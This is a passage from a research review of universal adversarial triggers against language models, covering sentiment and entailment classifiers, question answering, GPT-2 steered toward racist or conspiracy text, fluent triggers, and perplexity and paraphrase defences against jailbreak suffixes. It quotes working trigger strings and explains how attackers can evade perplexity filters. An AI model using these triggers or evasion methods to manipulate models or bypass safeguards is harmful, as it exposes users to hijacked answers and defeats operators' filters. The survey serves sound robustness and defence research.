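Nearly all the words found in the untargeted attack were scientific or technical terms such as "astrobiology", and the classifier labelled most of the articles as science and technology. Behjati and colleagues suggest that this topic is an easy target because its vocabulary rarely appears in other news. Part of the effect therefore arises because the added words are evidence for the new label, as "dreadful" would be if added to the start of a film review.

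A third attack from 2019, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, adds the same small vector to the embedding of every token, so it works on texts of any length. But the altered embeddings may not match any real words, so the attack is more useful for testing the network than for harming its users.

### Film reviews

For their sentiment test, Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM that reads each review in both directions. The model was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and classified 86.4 percent of test sentences correctly. They used a published list to keep sentiment words out of the trigger.

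The search for a trigger that makes the model classify positive reviews as negative returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. The search for a trigger with the opposite effect returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers were more effective. In the positive-to-negative attack, a single word lowered accuracy to 46 percent and ten words lowered it to 13 percent.

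The ban on sentiment words makes these results more informative, but it can miss neutral words that tend to appear in positive or negative reviews. Arockiaraj and colleagues counted the words in positive training reviews, leaving out very common ones, and found "comedy" among the top three. The word expresses no judgement, so a list of sentiment words may well omit it, but a classifier can still learn that it usually accompanies praise. No explanation this simple accounts for "zoning tapping fiennes", and Wallace and colleagues did not trace that trigger to the training data.

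They also attacked a model that uses ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it. Such a model has no fixed table of word embeddings to search, so they searched over characters and added one invented four-character word. This reduced accuracy from 89.1 to 51.5 percent on positive reviews and from 90.1 to 52.2 percent on negative ones. This attack is weaker than the three-word attack but arguably more surprising, because a meaningless four-character string can't be evidence for either label.

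Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to repair the sentiment classifier by repeatedly finding new triggers and retraining it on reviews that contained them. Before retraining, a negative-to-positive attack reduced its accuracy to 3 percent. After 100 rounds, accuracy under attack was 49 percent, and accuracy on ordinary reviews had risen slightly, from 82 to 84 percent. Mixing in the original reviews worked less well, giving 33 percent under attack and lowering ordinary accuracy to about 78 percent. The retrained classifier was still vulnerable, and results fluctuated enough between rounds that the exact figures are not very reliable.

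### Sentence pairs

The second task was *natural language inference*. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels for how they relate. If the premise is "A man plays a guitar on a stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" follows from it (*entailment*), "The man is famous" may or may not be true (*neutral*), and "The man is asleep" conflicts with it (*contradiction*). The pairs came from SNLI, a large dataset of labeled sentence pairs.

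Wallace and colleagues searched for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis. They averaged the gradients of ESIM, a recurrent model, and Decomposable Attention (DA), which matches words in one sentence with words in the other. They kept a third model, DA with ELMo embeddings, out of the search to test transfer. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent without a trigger and its average accuracy with the five best trigger words for each true label.

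| True label | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.0 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

Adding any one of the words "nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" or "championship" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90 percent to under 2 percent in all three models. The average drop was largest in the held-out model. "Nobody" and "never" made the DA model answer "contradiction" on at least 95 percent of entailment pairs, and the other three words made it answer "neutral" on at least 94 percent.

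Some of these new answers may not be errors, because "nobody" and "never" are negations, and a hypothesis that begins with one may no longer follow from the premise. The same problem arose when *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) applied the search to a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The strongest triggers were often words such as "not" and "nowhere", which changed the meaning of the claim and made the supposedly wrong label right. To address this, the paper proposed adding to the search a second model that scores how close the changed claim is in meaning to the original.

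A milder version of the objection applies to words without a negation. Entailment requires the whole hypothesis to follow from the premise, so adding almost any new information to the hypothesis can turn entailment into neutral. If the premise doesn't mention the guitarist's mood, "neutral" is a defensible answer once the hypothesis begins with "sad". The near-zero accuracies therefore probably overstate how badly the models failed. But meaning alone can't explain why these particular words worked so reliably, and Wallace and colleagues found a better explanation in the training data.

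### Word-label correlations in the dataset

The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI tended to reuse a few easy strategies. For example, a quick way to contradict a description of people doing something is to write that nobody is there, or that they are asleep. A model can then score well by associating "nobody" and "sleeping" with contradiction, without comparing the two sentences. Researchers call such patterns *dataset artefacts*.

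To measure them, Wallace and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the probability that a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90 percent of the pairs whose hypothesis contains a certain word are, the ratio in the second form is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0. They added 100 to the counts before computing PMI to keep rare words that happen to occur with only one label from reaching the top of the ranking.

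The triggers matched the artefacts closely. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and "sleeping", "cats" and "nothing" were all in the top 0.1 percent. Triggers that pushed answers towards neutral, such as "joyously", "winning" and "vacation", also ranked near the top for that label. But "adoptive", another neutral trigger, was only in the 27th percentile, so some triggers work for reasons that PMI doesn't capture.

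The correlation between triggers and artefacts could have been a coincidence, so Wallace and colleagues tested it directly. They skipped the search and put words with very high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. The DA model's accuracy dropped to 2.3 percent with "no", 3.8 percent with "naked" and 1.5 percent with "tv". The "tv" result is the most informative because the word lowered accuracy more than "no" did, even though it isn't a negation.

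The rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues suggests that an attacker barely needs the gradient on SNLI. They sampled words at random and kept the one with the best loss, "sisters", which cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0 to 0.6 percent. The gradient search found "mars", which cut it to 0.1 percent. Effective words are apparently so common in SNLI's vocabulary that a modest random sample contains one.

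Shared artefacts also help explain the transfer result. All three models learned from the same hypotheses, so they could all learn the same correlations despite their different designs and embeddings. The experiment is good evidence that a trigger can transfer between models with the same training data, but much weaker evidence about models trained on different data, which is the harder case that arises with universal suffixes for chat models.

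### Why triggers rarely produce entailment

The attack was much less effective on contradiction pairs, where average accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points, compared with about 90 points on entailment pairs. The answers that changed moved to neutral, not entailment. Without a trigger, the DA model mistook 5.1 percent of contradictions for entailment. With each of the five best words, this share fell below 3 percent. Arockiaraj and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to turn contradictions into entailments. Accuracy started at 80 percent, and no method brought it below 66 percent.

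Wallace and colleagues suspect that another artefact is responsible. In this kind of data, a hypothesis that repeats many words from its premise is usually entailed, so models learn to treat overlap as a sign of entailment. Putting "guitar" in front of a hypothesis would increase the overlap for the pair about the guitarist on the stage but not for one about dogs on a beach. A universal trigger is the same for every pair, so it can't make use of a cue that depends on the premise.

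This explanation fits the results, but the 2019 study included no experiment to test it, such as choosing a different word for each pair to raise the overlap. There is also a logical reason to expect the asymmetry. Adding words to a hypothesis usually makes it a stronger claim, which can break entailment but will seldom remove a contradiction. A model that understood the task perfectly would therefore show some of the same pattern.

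Some words have a high PMI with entailment, including "least" and "near", which both rank in the top 0.1 percent. But a percentile only shows how a word ranks against others for the same label, so the strongest word for entailment may have a much weaker link to its label than "nobody" has to contradiction.

A fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of success for an attack with a chosen target. When Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to turn neutral pairs into entailments, the word "mars" cut accuracy on those pairs from 88 to 1 percent. But their search had returned the same word for turning entailments into contradictions, so most of the neutral pairs probably became contradictions too.

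### Transformer classifiers

None of the sentiment and entailment models that Wallace and colleagues attacked was a *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. Transformers process all the tokens of a text together instead of one after another. Later work shows that they share some of the same weaknesses, but less uniformly. For example, the fact-checking model with the negation triggers was RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019.

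In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for artefacts in MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, and tested whether RoBERTa and an older transformer, BERT, rely on them. A language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests selected ten that were linked to a label. For each pattern, another language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gave the linked label a lower probability, it had been using the pattern.

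BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The ten included three forms of word overlap, linked to entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, linked to contradiction. Wallace and colleagues cited negation to explain why triggers work and overlap to explain why they fail to produce entailment. RoBERTa did not use three contradiction patterns that BERT used. On a test set designed to catch models that depend on overlap, RoBERTa scored 74 percent and BERT scored 52 percent.

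Pairs with a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, yet neither model used the pattern. A high PMI therefore shows only that a model could have learned a cue. Finding out whether it did requires testing the model, as Wallace and colleagues did by inserting high-PMI words directly.

On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 sentiment-word patterns on BERT and found that it used none of them as a shortcut. They had expected this because sentiment words express the label, so their correlation with it is legitimate. The result supports the decision to ban such words from triggers, but it doesn't show whether unrelated words like "zoning" would flip a transformer's prediction. It also comes from a single training run per dataset.

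Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) provide the most direct evidence on newer models in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*. They used three small language models as classifiers by comparing the probabilities of answer words such as "yes" and "no", and searched for one short suffix that would lower accuracy on five tasks at once. Their search gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position of the suffix, then feeds the model an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. Because the probabilities can change gradually, the search can use ordinary gradient steps. The final suffix consists of the most probable token at each position.

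A four-token suffix optimised on the model Qwen2-1.5B cut its accuracy on film reviews from 91 to about 74 percent and on an entailment task from 83 to about 77 percent. The drops were larger with four worked examples in the prompt, from 76 to about 46 percent on film reviews and from 83 to about 65 percent on entailment, although Soor and colleagues describe such examples as partial protection. Longer suffixes did not work better, whereas longer triggers did in 2019.

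These drops can't be compared directly with the fall from 90 percent to under 1 percent, because the two studies measured accuracy differently. Wallace and colleagues used examples that all had the same true label, so a trigger that always forces another label produces a score of zero. Soor and colleagues measured accuracy on all examples together. If a task has two equally common labels, a suffix that forces the same answer every time still leaves accuracy at 50 percent. Something like this may have happened when they transferred their suffixes to Phi-1.5. Three different suffixes lowered its accuracy on film reviews by exactly the same amount, and the three drops on entailment also matched each other. This would be expected if each suffix made the model give one answer to nearly every example.

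Soor and colleagues also ran a version of the 2019 search as a baseline. Without worked examples, its four-token suffix changed Qwen2's accuracy by at most three points on any of the five tasks. This is weak evidence that transformers resist the original method, because the baseline searched for one suffix for all five tasks and picked the tokens nearest to an updated embedding. That selection step is closer to the method of Behjati and colleagues than to the original search, which checks a shortlist of candidates on the true loss.

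## The same search applied to question answering and text generation

Wallace and colleagues also ran their search on models that return text instead of a label, and they needed only a new loss for each task. One task was reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by copying words from a paragraph. The other was open-ended writing with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

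### An answer placed inside the trigger

The reading-comprehension data came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a *span*, a run of consecutive words in the paragraph. An attacker who can edit a web page might add text to make a search engine or home assistant give users the wrong answer.

The model can only copy text from the paragraph, so the attacker puts the desired answer inside the trigger. Wallace and colleagues chose "donald trump" for *who* questions, "january 2014" for *when*, "new york" for *where* and a violent phrase for *why*. The search kept these words fixed and optimised the words around them. One resulting trigger for *where* questions was "; into where : new york where people where where".

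A model of this kind gives every word in the paragraph one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. If the chosen answer runs from position $i$ to position $j$, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_{\text{start}}(i)-\log p_{\text{end}}(j)$$

and the search averages it over many paragraphs and questions of the same type. Beam search improved these triggers substantially, though it had made little difference for classification.

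The researchers targeted BiDAF, a recurrent model they picked for its simplicity. They searched for triggers on 2,000 questions, tested them on other questions, and counted a success only when the model returned exactly the chosen answer. They then tried the triggers on three models not used in the search. These were QANet, which has a different design, and two variants of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also reads words character by character. Each cell in the table gives two success rates in percent. The first is for a trigger optimised on one BiDAF model, and the second is for a trigger optimised on two BiDAF models that differ only in their training seed.

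| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo variant | Character variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 / 31.6 | 14.2 / 14.2 | 49.7 / 49.7 | 20.6 / 20.6 |
| Who | 48.3 / 34.4 | 21.9 / 28.9 | 4.2 / 7.3 | 15.4 / 33.5 |
| When | 44.0 / 39.4 | 20.8 / 25.1 | 31.4 / 24.8 | 18.0 / 18.4 |
| Where | 46.7 / 42.9 | 9.4 / 14.4 | 5.9 / 30.7 | 9.4 / 8.4 |

Both searches found the same trigger for *why* questions. For the other three types, adding a second model raised the average success rate on the held-out models from 15 to 21 percent, with gains in seven of the nine cases, but the triggers' success rate on the original BiDAF fell by 4 to 14 points.

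Some of this transfer depends little on the search. When Wallace and colleagues inserted "january 2014" alone, QANet returned it for 19 percent of *when* questions and the ELMo variant for 27 percent. With the two-model trigger, both models returned it for 25 percent. Many paragraphs presumably contain few dates, so any added date has a fair chance of being chosen.

The triggers also affected the transformer BERT. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, measured F1, a score that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. BERT's F1 fell by 8 to 9 points on *who*, *when* and *where* questions and by 17 points on *why* questions. If every successful attack replaced a fully correct answer with a wrong one, a 9-point fall would mean about one success in eleven questions.

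### What the question-answering models respond to

Wallace and colleagues ran several tests to learn why the triggers work. The table gives success rates in percent on BiDAF. The rows on shuffling and moving give results for the two-model triggers.

| Test | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer alone | 0.6 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| Answer among high-PMI words | 0.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
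| Two-model trigger | 31.6 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| Words shuffled, average of ten orders | 1.7 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Words shuffled, best of ten orders | 6.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| Trigger moved to the end | 37.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| Question cut to its question word | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Another test replaced the answer in the trigger, for example changing "new york" to "los angeles", and left the surrounding words unchanged. The new answers succeeded on 41 to 49 percent of questions, and on *why* questions the rate rose from 32 to 45 percent. The surrounding words therefore promote other phrases of the right type too.

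These words may be dataset artefacts, like "nobody" in the entailment data. To check, Wallace and colleagues took the four words on either side of each correct answer and computed their PMI with the question type. "Because" had the highest PMI of any word before the answers to *why* questions. But several trigger words had low PMI, and "how", which is in the *who* trigger, never appeared in the four words before the answer to a *who* question.

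They also built triggers from artefacts. For each question type, they surrounded the answer with words drawn at random from the ten with the highest PMI, and kept the best of 20 attempts. These words account for 12 of the 21 points that the two-model trigger gains over the answer alone on *who* questions, but only 3 of 26 points on *where* questions, less than 1 of 11 on *when* questions and none of the gain on *why* questions. Twenty random attempts are a much weaker search than the gradient method, so these figures may understate the effect of word association.

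Association seems to matter more for transfer. Excluding *why* questions, the high-PMI triggers succeeded 18 percent of the time on the three held-out models, against 15 percent for triggers optimised on one BiDAF. The comparison favours the high-PMI triggers, because the researchers chose the best ones by their average success on all the models, including these three. Still, the result suggests that associations the models share from being trained on SQuAD explain a good part of the transfer.

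A different shortcut, choosing an answer by its type, explains more of the triggers' success on BiDAF itself. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) describes a paragraph about the hacking of Sony Pictures that contains only one date. BiDAF gives the same correct answer whether it receives the full question or only the word "When", because it can look for a date. When Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 96 percent of *why* questions and 100 percent of the rest. Given only the answer type, BiDAF almost always chose the trigger's answer over every other candidate in the paragraph.

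Success rates on full questions stay below 50 percent, so the other words in a question must stop the attack in most cases. BiDAF clearly uses these words, since Sugawara and colleagues found that it gave exactly the right answer to 68 percent of full questions but to only 7 percent when it saw just the first word. Plausibly, the question word makes the trigger's answer a strong candidate, and the attack succeeds when the rest of the question doesn't favour another candidate strongly enough.

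Chen and Durrett's results support this account. They built a model that matches each part of a question to a part of the paragraph, so that an answer of the right type in the wrong context gets a low score. The 2019 triggers lowered its F1 by 2 to 6 points and BERT's by 8 to 17.

Word order also matters, which neither association nor type matching explains. Shuffling the words reduced success on average, most of all for the *why* trigger, although for the other three types the best of ten orders came within four points of the original. The search had optimised all the triggers for the beginning of the paragraph. Moving them to the end cut success by more than half on *who* and *when* questions but slightly raised it on *why* questions.

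Removing any word from a trigger always weakened it on BiDAF, but some removals greatly improved transfer. On the ELMo variant, a shortened *why* trigger succeeded on 73 percent of questions, up from 50, and a shortened *where* trigger on 51 percent, up from 31. The 2019 paper's abstract gives the ELMo figure for *why* questions, which is more than twice the success rate on BiDAF. The words that hurt transfer had apparently been fitted to quirks of BiDAF. The researchers had to query the ELMo variant to find out which words to remove, so an attacker would need at least black-box access to the target.

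### Steering what GPT-2 writes

GPT-2 continues a text one token at a time and, unlike later chat models, was not trained to refuse requests. The attacker puts the trigger before the user's text, so the output starts right after the user's last word. If that text is "my mother", a fluent model will complete the sentence, and a sentence fixed in advance would rarely fit. Wallace and colleagues therefore considered it impossible to force one exact output for every input, and looked for triggers that produce a certain kind of content instead.

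The content they chose was racist text. For a set $Y$ of target sentences, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Y,\;x\sim D}\ \sum_{i}\log\big(1-p(y_i\mid t,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the next token of a target sentence after the trigger $t$, the user's text $x$ and the earlier tokens of the sentence. Each term falls as that probability rises. The researchers first used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as user text. They later found that thirty racist sentences they had written themselves, with no user text in the search at all, gave similar results.

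The trigger had six tokens, most of them fragments that make no sense together, and ended with a word for a racial group. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 texts with the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 and labelled them by hand. Of these, 63 percent contained an explicitly racist statement, and all but 2 percent were offensive or at least about race. The published shares for the four labels add up to 110 percent, so at least one is wrong or some texts received two labels. The same trigger produced explicit racism in 58 percent of texts from the 345-million-weight version, whose output was also more fluent.

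The trigger's last word does not explain the effect by itself. Given only that word, GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text in 2 percent of 100 samples. Replacing the word in the trigger with the name of another group still produced racist text.

All 100 texts started from the trigger alone, so these percentages do not measure universality. The paper shows a few outputs in which a user's text follows the trigger, but gives no success rate for them.

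Later work has aimed at exact outputs. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) searches for prompts that make a larger GPT-2 model produce a particular string, though with no user text in between. *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one fixed suffix to make a chat model give the same exact reply to many different requests. A chat model starts a new message instead of finishing the user's sentence, which removes the obstacle that Wallace and colleagues described.

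### Bias, topic and stance

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, used the search both to create bias between groups of people and to reduce it. They worked with *regard*, a measure of how favourably a text presents the person it describes. Write $F(r,g)$ for the total log-probability that the model gives to sample texts with regard $r$ after the trigger and a mention of group $g$. To make the model write negatively about group 1 and positively about group 2, they searched for the trigger that maximises

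$$F(\text{neg},1)+F(\text{pos},2)-F(\text{pos},1)-F(\text{neg},2)$$

To reduce bias, they instead rewarded positive and neutral texts about both groups and penalised negative ones. Both kinds of trigger had the intended effect on the small GPT-2.

Sheng and colleagues also tested a bias-reducing trigger on DialoGPT, a conversational model, with questions such as what a named person was known for. This experiment comes closer to a test of universality, because a question follows the trigger and many of the names had not been used in the search. Without the trigger, average regard for those new names was 0.31 for typically Black names and 0.39 for typically White names. With the trigger, it was 0.53 and 0.51.

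The trigger may achieve this largely by changing the subject. It contains "MIT", and in one example DialoGPT replied that the person was a professor there. On GPT-2, a trigger with words about photography and nature led to texts about those subjects, and one that named video games led to texts about games.

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, asked whether an attacker can control the opinion GPT-2 expresses as well as the topic. They chose four topics: vaccine safety, climate change, the shape of the Earth, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each topic, they ran the search with supporting target sentences, opposing ones, and a mixture of both. They obtained 50 triggers from each of these twelve searches, then generated and labelled 20 texts per trigger.

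The table shows the share of texts that were on topic, in percent. Each range covers the three kinds of target sentence.

| Topic | Average of 50 triggers | Best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 83–88 | 100 |
| Climate change | 73–86 | 100 |
| PizzaGate | 17–50 | 50–95 |
| Shape of the Earth | 6–19 | 55–75 |

The 2019 result therefore extends beyond racist text, though some topics were much harder to trigger than others. The figures for the best triggers are somewhat inflated because Heidenreich and Williams chose each one using the same 20 texts on which they report its success.

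Stance was harder to control. Texts about climate change tended to accept that humans are causing it, and texts about vaccines tended to oppose them. Target sentences that took the opposite side weakened these tendencies at most. One search with sentences that denied human-caused climate change found a trigger that produced more texts affirming it than any trigger found with supporting sentences. On PizzaGate and the shape of the Earth, the stance of the output followed the targets to some extent, but fewer texts were on topic.

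Many of these triggers contain words related to the topic. One that worked for the shape of the Earth includes "theories", "earth" and "spherical". Such words are not enough, since another trigger containing "Earth" and "relativity" led only to texts about physics.

### What the parts of a GPT-2 trigger do

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, found that the 2019 trigger also makes Meta's OPT-350M produce racist text. Deleting tokens from the left made such text less frequent. They then tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words. Only six produced coherent racist text, and in five of those the word for a racial group still came last.

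Replacing that word with a nationality also led to offensive text about the people named, even though the target sentences had not mentioned them. But when Subhash and colleagues tried 100 random English words in its place, only five produced problematic output. Like the question-answering triggers, this one works partly as a template in which the attacker can swap one word for another of a suitable kind. The researchers tested only this trigger, so other GPT-2 triggers may behave differently.

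Subhash and colleagues propose that a trigger works because the model represents it much like the text it was optimised to produce. To test this, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer representations of the words in each sentence, reduced the averages to fewer dimensions and compared them. The 2019 trigger was closer to racist sentences, including ones the search had not used, than to positive sentences about the same groups. Triggers for anti-vaccination and flat-Earth text were close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and the model's output sometimes took the opposite side. This fits Heidenreich and Williams's finding that topic is easier to control than stance. Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions can distort distances, and similar representations do not by themselves show what causes the output.

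The importance of the last word may be a general property of such prompts. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a related search on newer models to find ten-token prompts that each make the model write a particular sentence. They could shorten 73 percent of the prompts for their main model without changing the output, but they could almost never remove the last token. It usually formed a natural pair with the first token of the output, while most neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur together in the model's training data. Some of the other tokens they had to keep were loosely related to the output in meaning, and others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace.

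These prompts are not universal, and the model's output follows them directly, as it did in the 2019 sample of 100 texts. In a real attack with the trigger placed in front, the user's text would come between the trigger and the output, so the last trigger token could not lead directly into the model's first word.

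## Triggers that read like ordinary language, and the filters meant to catch the others

Most of the triggers found in 2019 are easy to notice because nobody would write them. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, counted how often the words of "zoning tapping fiennes" occur in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The average was 14 times, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. A language model also assigns such strings very low probability, so a company can use the model to screen its inputs. An attacker can respond by looking for a *fluent trigger*, which reads like ordinary language.

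### What a perplexity filter measures

For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity is 40. The filter flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the model gives each token of an ordinary review a probability of 1 in 40, and each token of a three-token nonsense trigger a probability of 1 in 40,000. If the trigger makes up a fraction $s$ of the tokens in the combined text, the perplexity of that text is $40\times1000^{s}$.

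| Text | Trigger's share of tokens | Perplexity | Flagged at a threshold of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 0% | 40 | No |
| Trigger alone | 100% | 40,000 | Yes |
| Trigger and 9 tokens of review | 25% | 225 | Yes |
| Trigger and 27 tokens of review | 10% | 80 | No |
| Trigger and 297 tokens of review | 1% | 43 | No |

The trigger is equally strange in every row, but the ordinary words in a long review lower the average score. A threshold of 60 would catch the fourth text, but it would also flag harmless reviews full of slang or unusual names. A filter could instead score the text ten tokens at a time. A window that contains the whole trigger then scores about 320 however long the review is, and if the trigger straddles two windows, one of them still scores about 160. But an average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 300, so a windowed filter can raise more false alarms.

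Human readers may overlook short triggers in long texts too. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, attacked a fake-news detector that was right 75 percent of the time. Adding three tokens to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5 percent on real news and 16 percent on fake news. When 78 people rated the readability of articles from 1 to 10, the trigger lowered the average for 500-word articles only from 7.4 to 7.0. The raters were not looking for an attack, so this is weak evidence that a moderator would miss the trigger.

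### Searching inside a text generator

Song and colleagues searched for fluent triggers by adjusting the input to a generator rather than the words themselves. The generator was a network that had learned to turn a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search follows the gradient to change these numbers so that the phrase raises the classifier's loss. Numbers too far from the starting point produce garbled text, so the search keeps them within a fixed distance of it, using the same projection step as the 2016 image search. An approximation lets the gradient pass through the generator's choice of words.

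The researchers ran the search from 256 random starting points and chose the final trigger by a combined score of the classifier's accuracy and how well GPT-2 predicted the phrase. They attacked an LSTM trained on film reviews and the entailment model ESIM, and kept sentiment words out of the film-review triggers. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent against their triggers, triggers from the 2019 search, and the most damaging of 256 random phrases from the generator.

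| True label | No trigger | Fluent, 3 words | Fluent, 8 words | 2019 search, 3 words | 2019 search, 8 words | Random phrase, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 43.2 |
| Negative | 82.6 | 20.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 39.7 |
| Entailment | 89.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral | 86.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Contradiction | 79.8 | 54.6 | 26.8 | 47.2 | 23.0 | 42.8 |

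On positive reviews, fluent triggers have 24 points less attack strength than non-fluent ones when they are three words long, and 11 points less when they are eight words long. On entailment pairs, fluent triggers are no weaker, but a random phrase works just as well.

Song and colleagues argue that there is no inherent trade-off between fluency and effectiveness. Among the 256 candidates for one attack, the correlation between accuracy and GPT-2's loss was only −0.08, so the more fluent candidates were about as effective as the others. Using GPT-2 to help choose the positive-review trigger reduced its perplexity from about 6,600 to 940 and changed accuracy by a tenth of a point. But every candidate came from the generator, so the correlation doesn't measure what the attacker gave up by using one. The gap between the two searches measures that better.

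Raters found the fluent triggers more natural than the earlier ones, but texts containing them still seemed less natural than unaltered text. In side-by-side comparisons, raters chose the fluent trigger over one from the 2019 search 78 percent of the time when they saw the triggers alone, and 61 percent of the time when the triggers were attached to real text. Judging one text at a time, they called 44 percent of texts with a fluent trigger natural, compared with 23 percent of texts with a 2019 trigger and 83 percent of unaltered texts.

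Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the 2019 search over words but allowed only words that fit common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalized triggers for high perplexity under GPT-2. The penalty is mild. Raising perplexity from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a hundredth of the penalty for a perplexity of 100,000, so the grammatical patterns probably account for much of the triggers' fluency. These triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91 to 4 percent and on negative reviews from 89 to 12 percent. The 2019 search had cut accuracy to 9 percent for both, so making the triggers fluent seems to have barely weakened the attack.

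### Model error or real evidence

The wording of the triggers explains this result. One is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and another, for the opposite direction, is "wondrously radiant vitality". Arockiaraj and colleagues had not banned sentiment words, so the search found short, grammatical judgments of the film. If a review opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film, a person would also hesitate over its label. Some of the reviews on which this trigger failed already moved from criticism to praise, such as one that calls a film "frustrating and still oddly likable". The classifier may have learned, sensibly, to give more weight to the later part of such a review.

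Song and colleagues banned sentiment words from their triggers, which makes their results harder to dismiss. But one of their triggers for positive reviews, "a flat explosion empty over", still contains "flat" and "empty", which reviewers use as criticisms. "Combined energy efficiency" is better evidence that the model is making an error. It has pleasant associations but expresses no opinion about a film, yet it cut accuracy on negative reviews from 83 to 20 percent.

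For sentence pairs, whether a changed answer is a real error depends on the original label. "He was jailed" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.1 percent, but like "sad" in the 2019 attack, it can make "neutral" a defensible answer. Contradiction pairs are a stricter test because adding words seldom removes a contradiction. An eight-word fluent trigger cut accuracy on these pairs from 80 to 27 percent, and most of the changed answers are probably real errors. But the trigger does not join grammatically to the hypothesis, which might leave a reader unsure what the sentence claims.

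The search favors words that suggest the target label, so a grammatical phrase made of those words tends to be real evidence for that label. A fluent trigger therefore exposes a model error only if people would still give the original label to the text with the trigger added. Neither team asked people to label these combined texts, so their success rates include both model errors and reasonable changes of answer, in unknown proportions.

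### Filtering and rewriting the input

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested three simple defences on chat models, including a perplexity filter, against a 20-token nonsense suffix that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix. On five models, the filter caught nearly every request with a suffix.

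The filter also flagged an average of 6 percent of ordinary instructions, or 9 percent when it scored them in windows. The researchers thought this was too many to reject outright, so they suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the new suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only a fifth passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes worked no better than no suffix at all. Shortening the suffixes to ten tokens raised average success from 32 to 52 percent and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17 to 32 percent. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of the time could not easily make a suffix both effective and fluent, but noted that better methods might change this.

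The second defence has another model paraphrase each prompt, which usually removes the nonsense text. This cut the attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 79 to 5 percent, the same rate as with no suffix. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10 to 15 percent. To show how an attacker might adapt, the researchers found a string that made a paraphrasing model repeat a ten-token adversarial suffix exactly, which required access to that model's weights.

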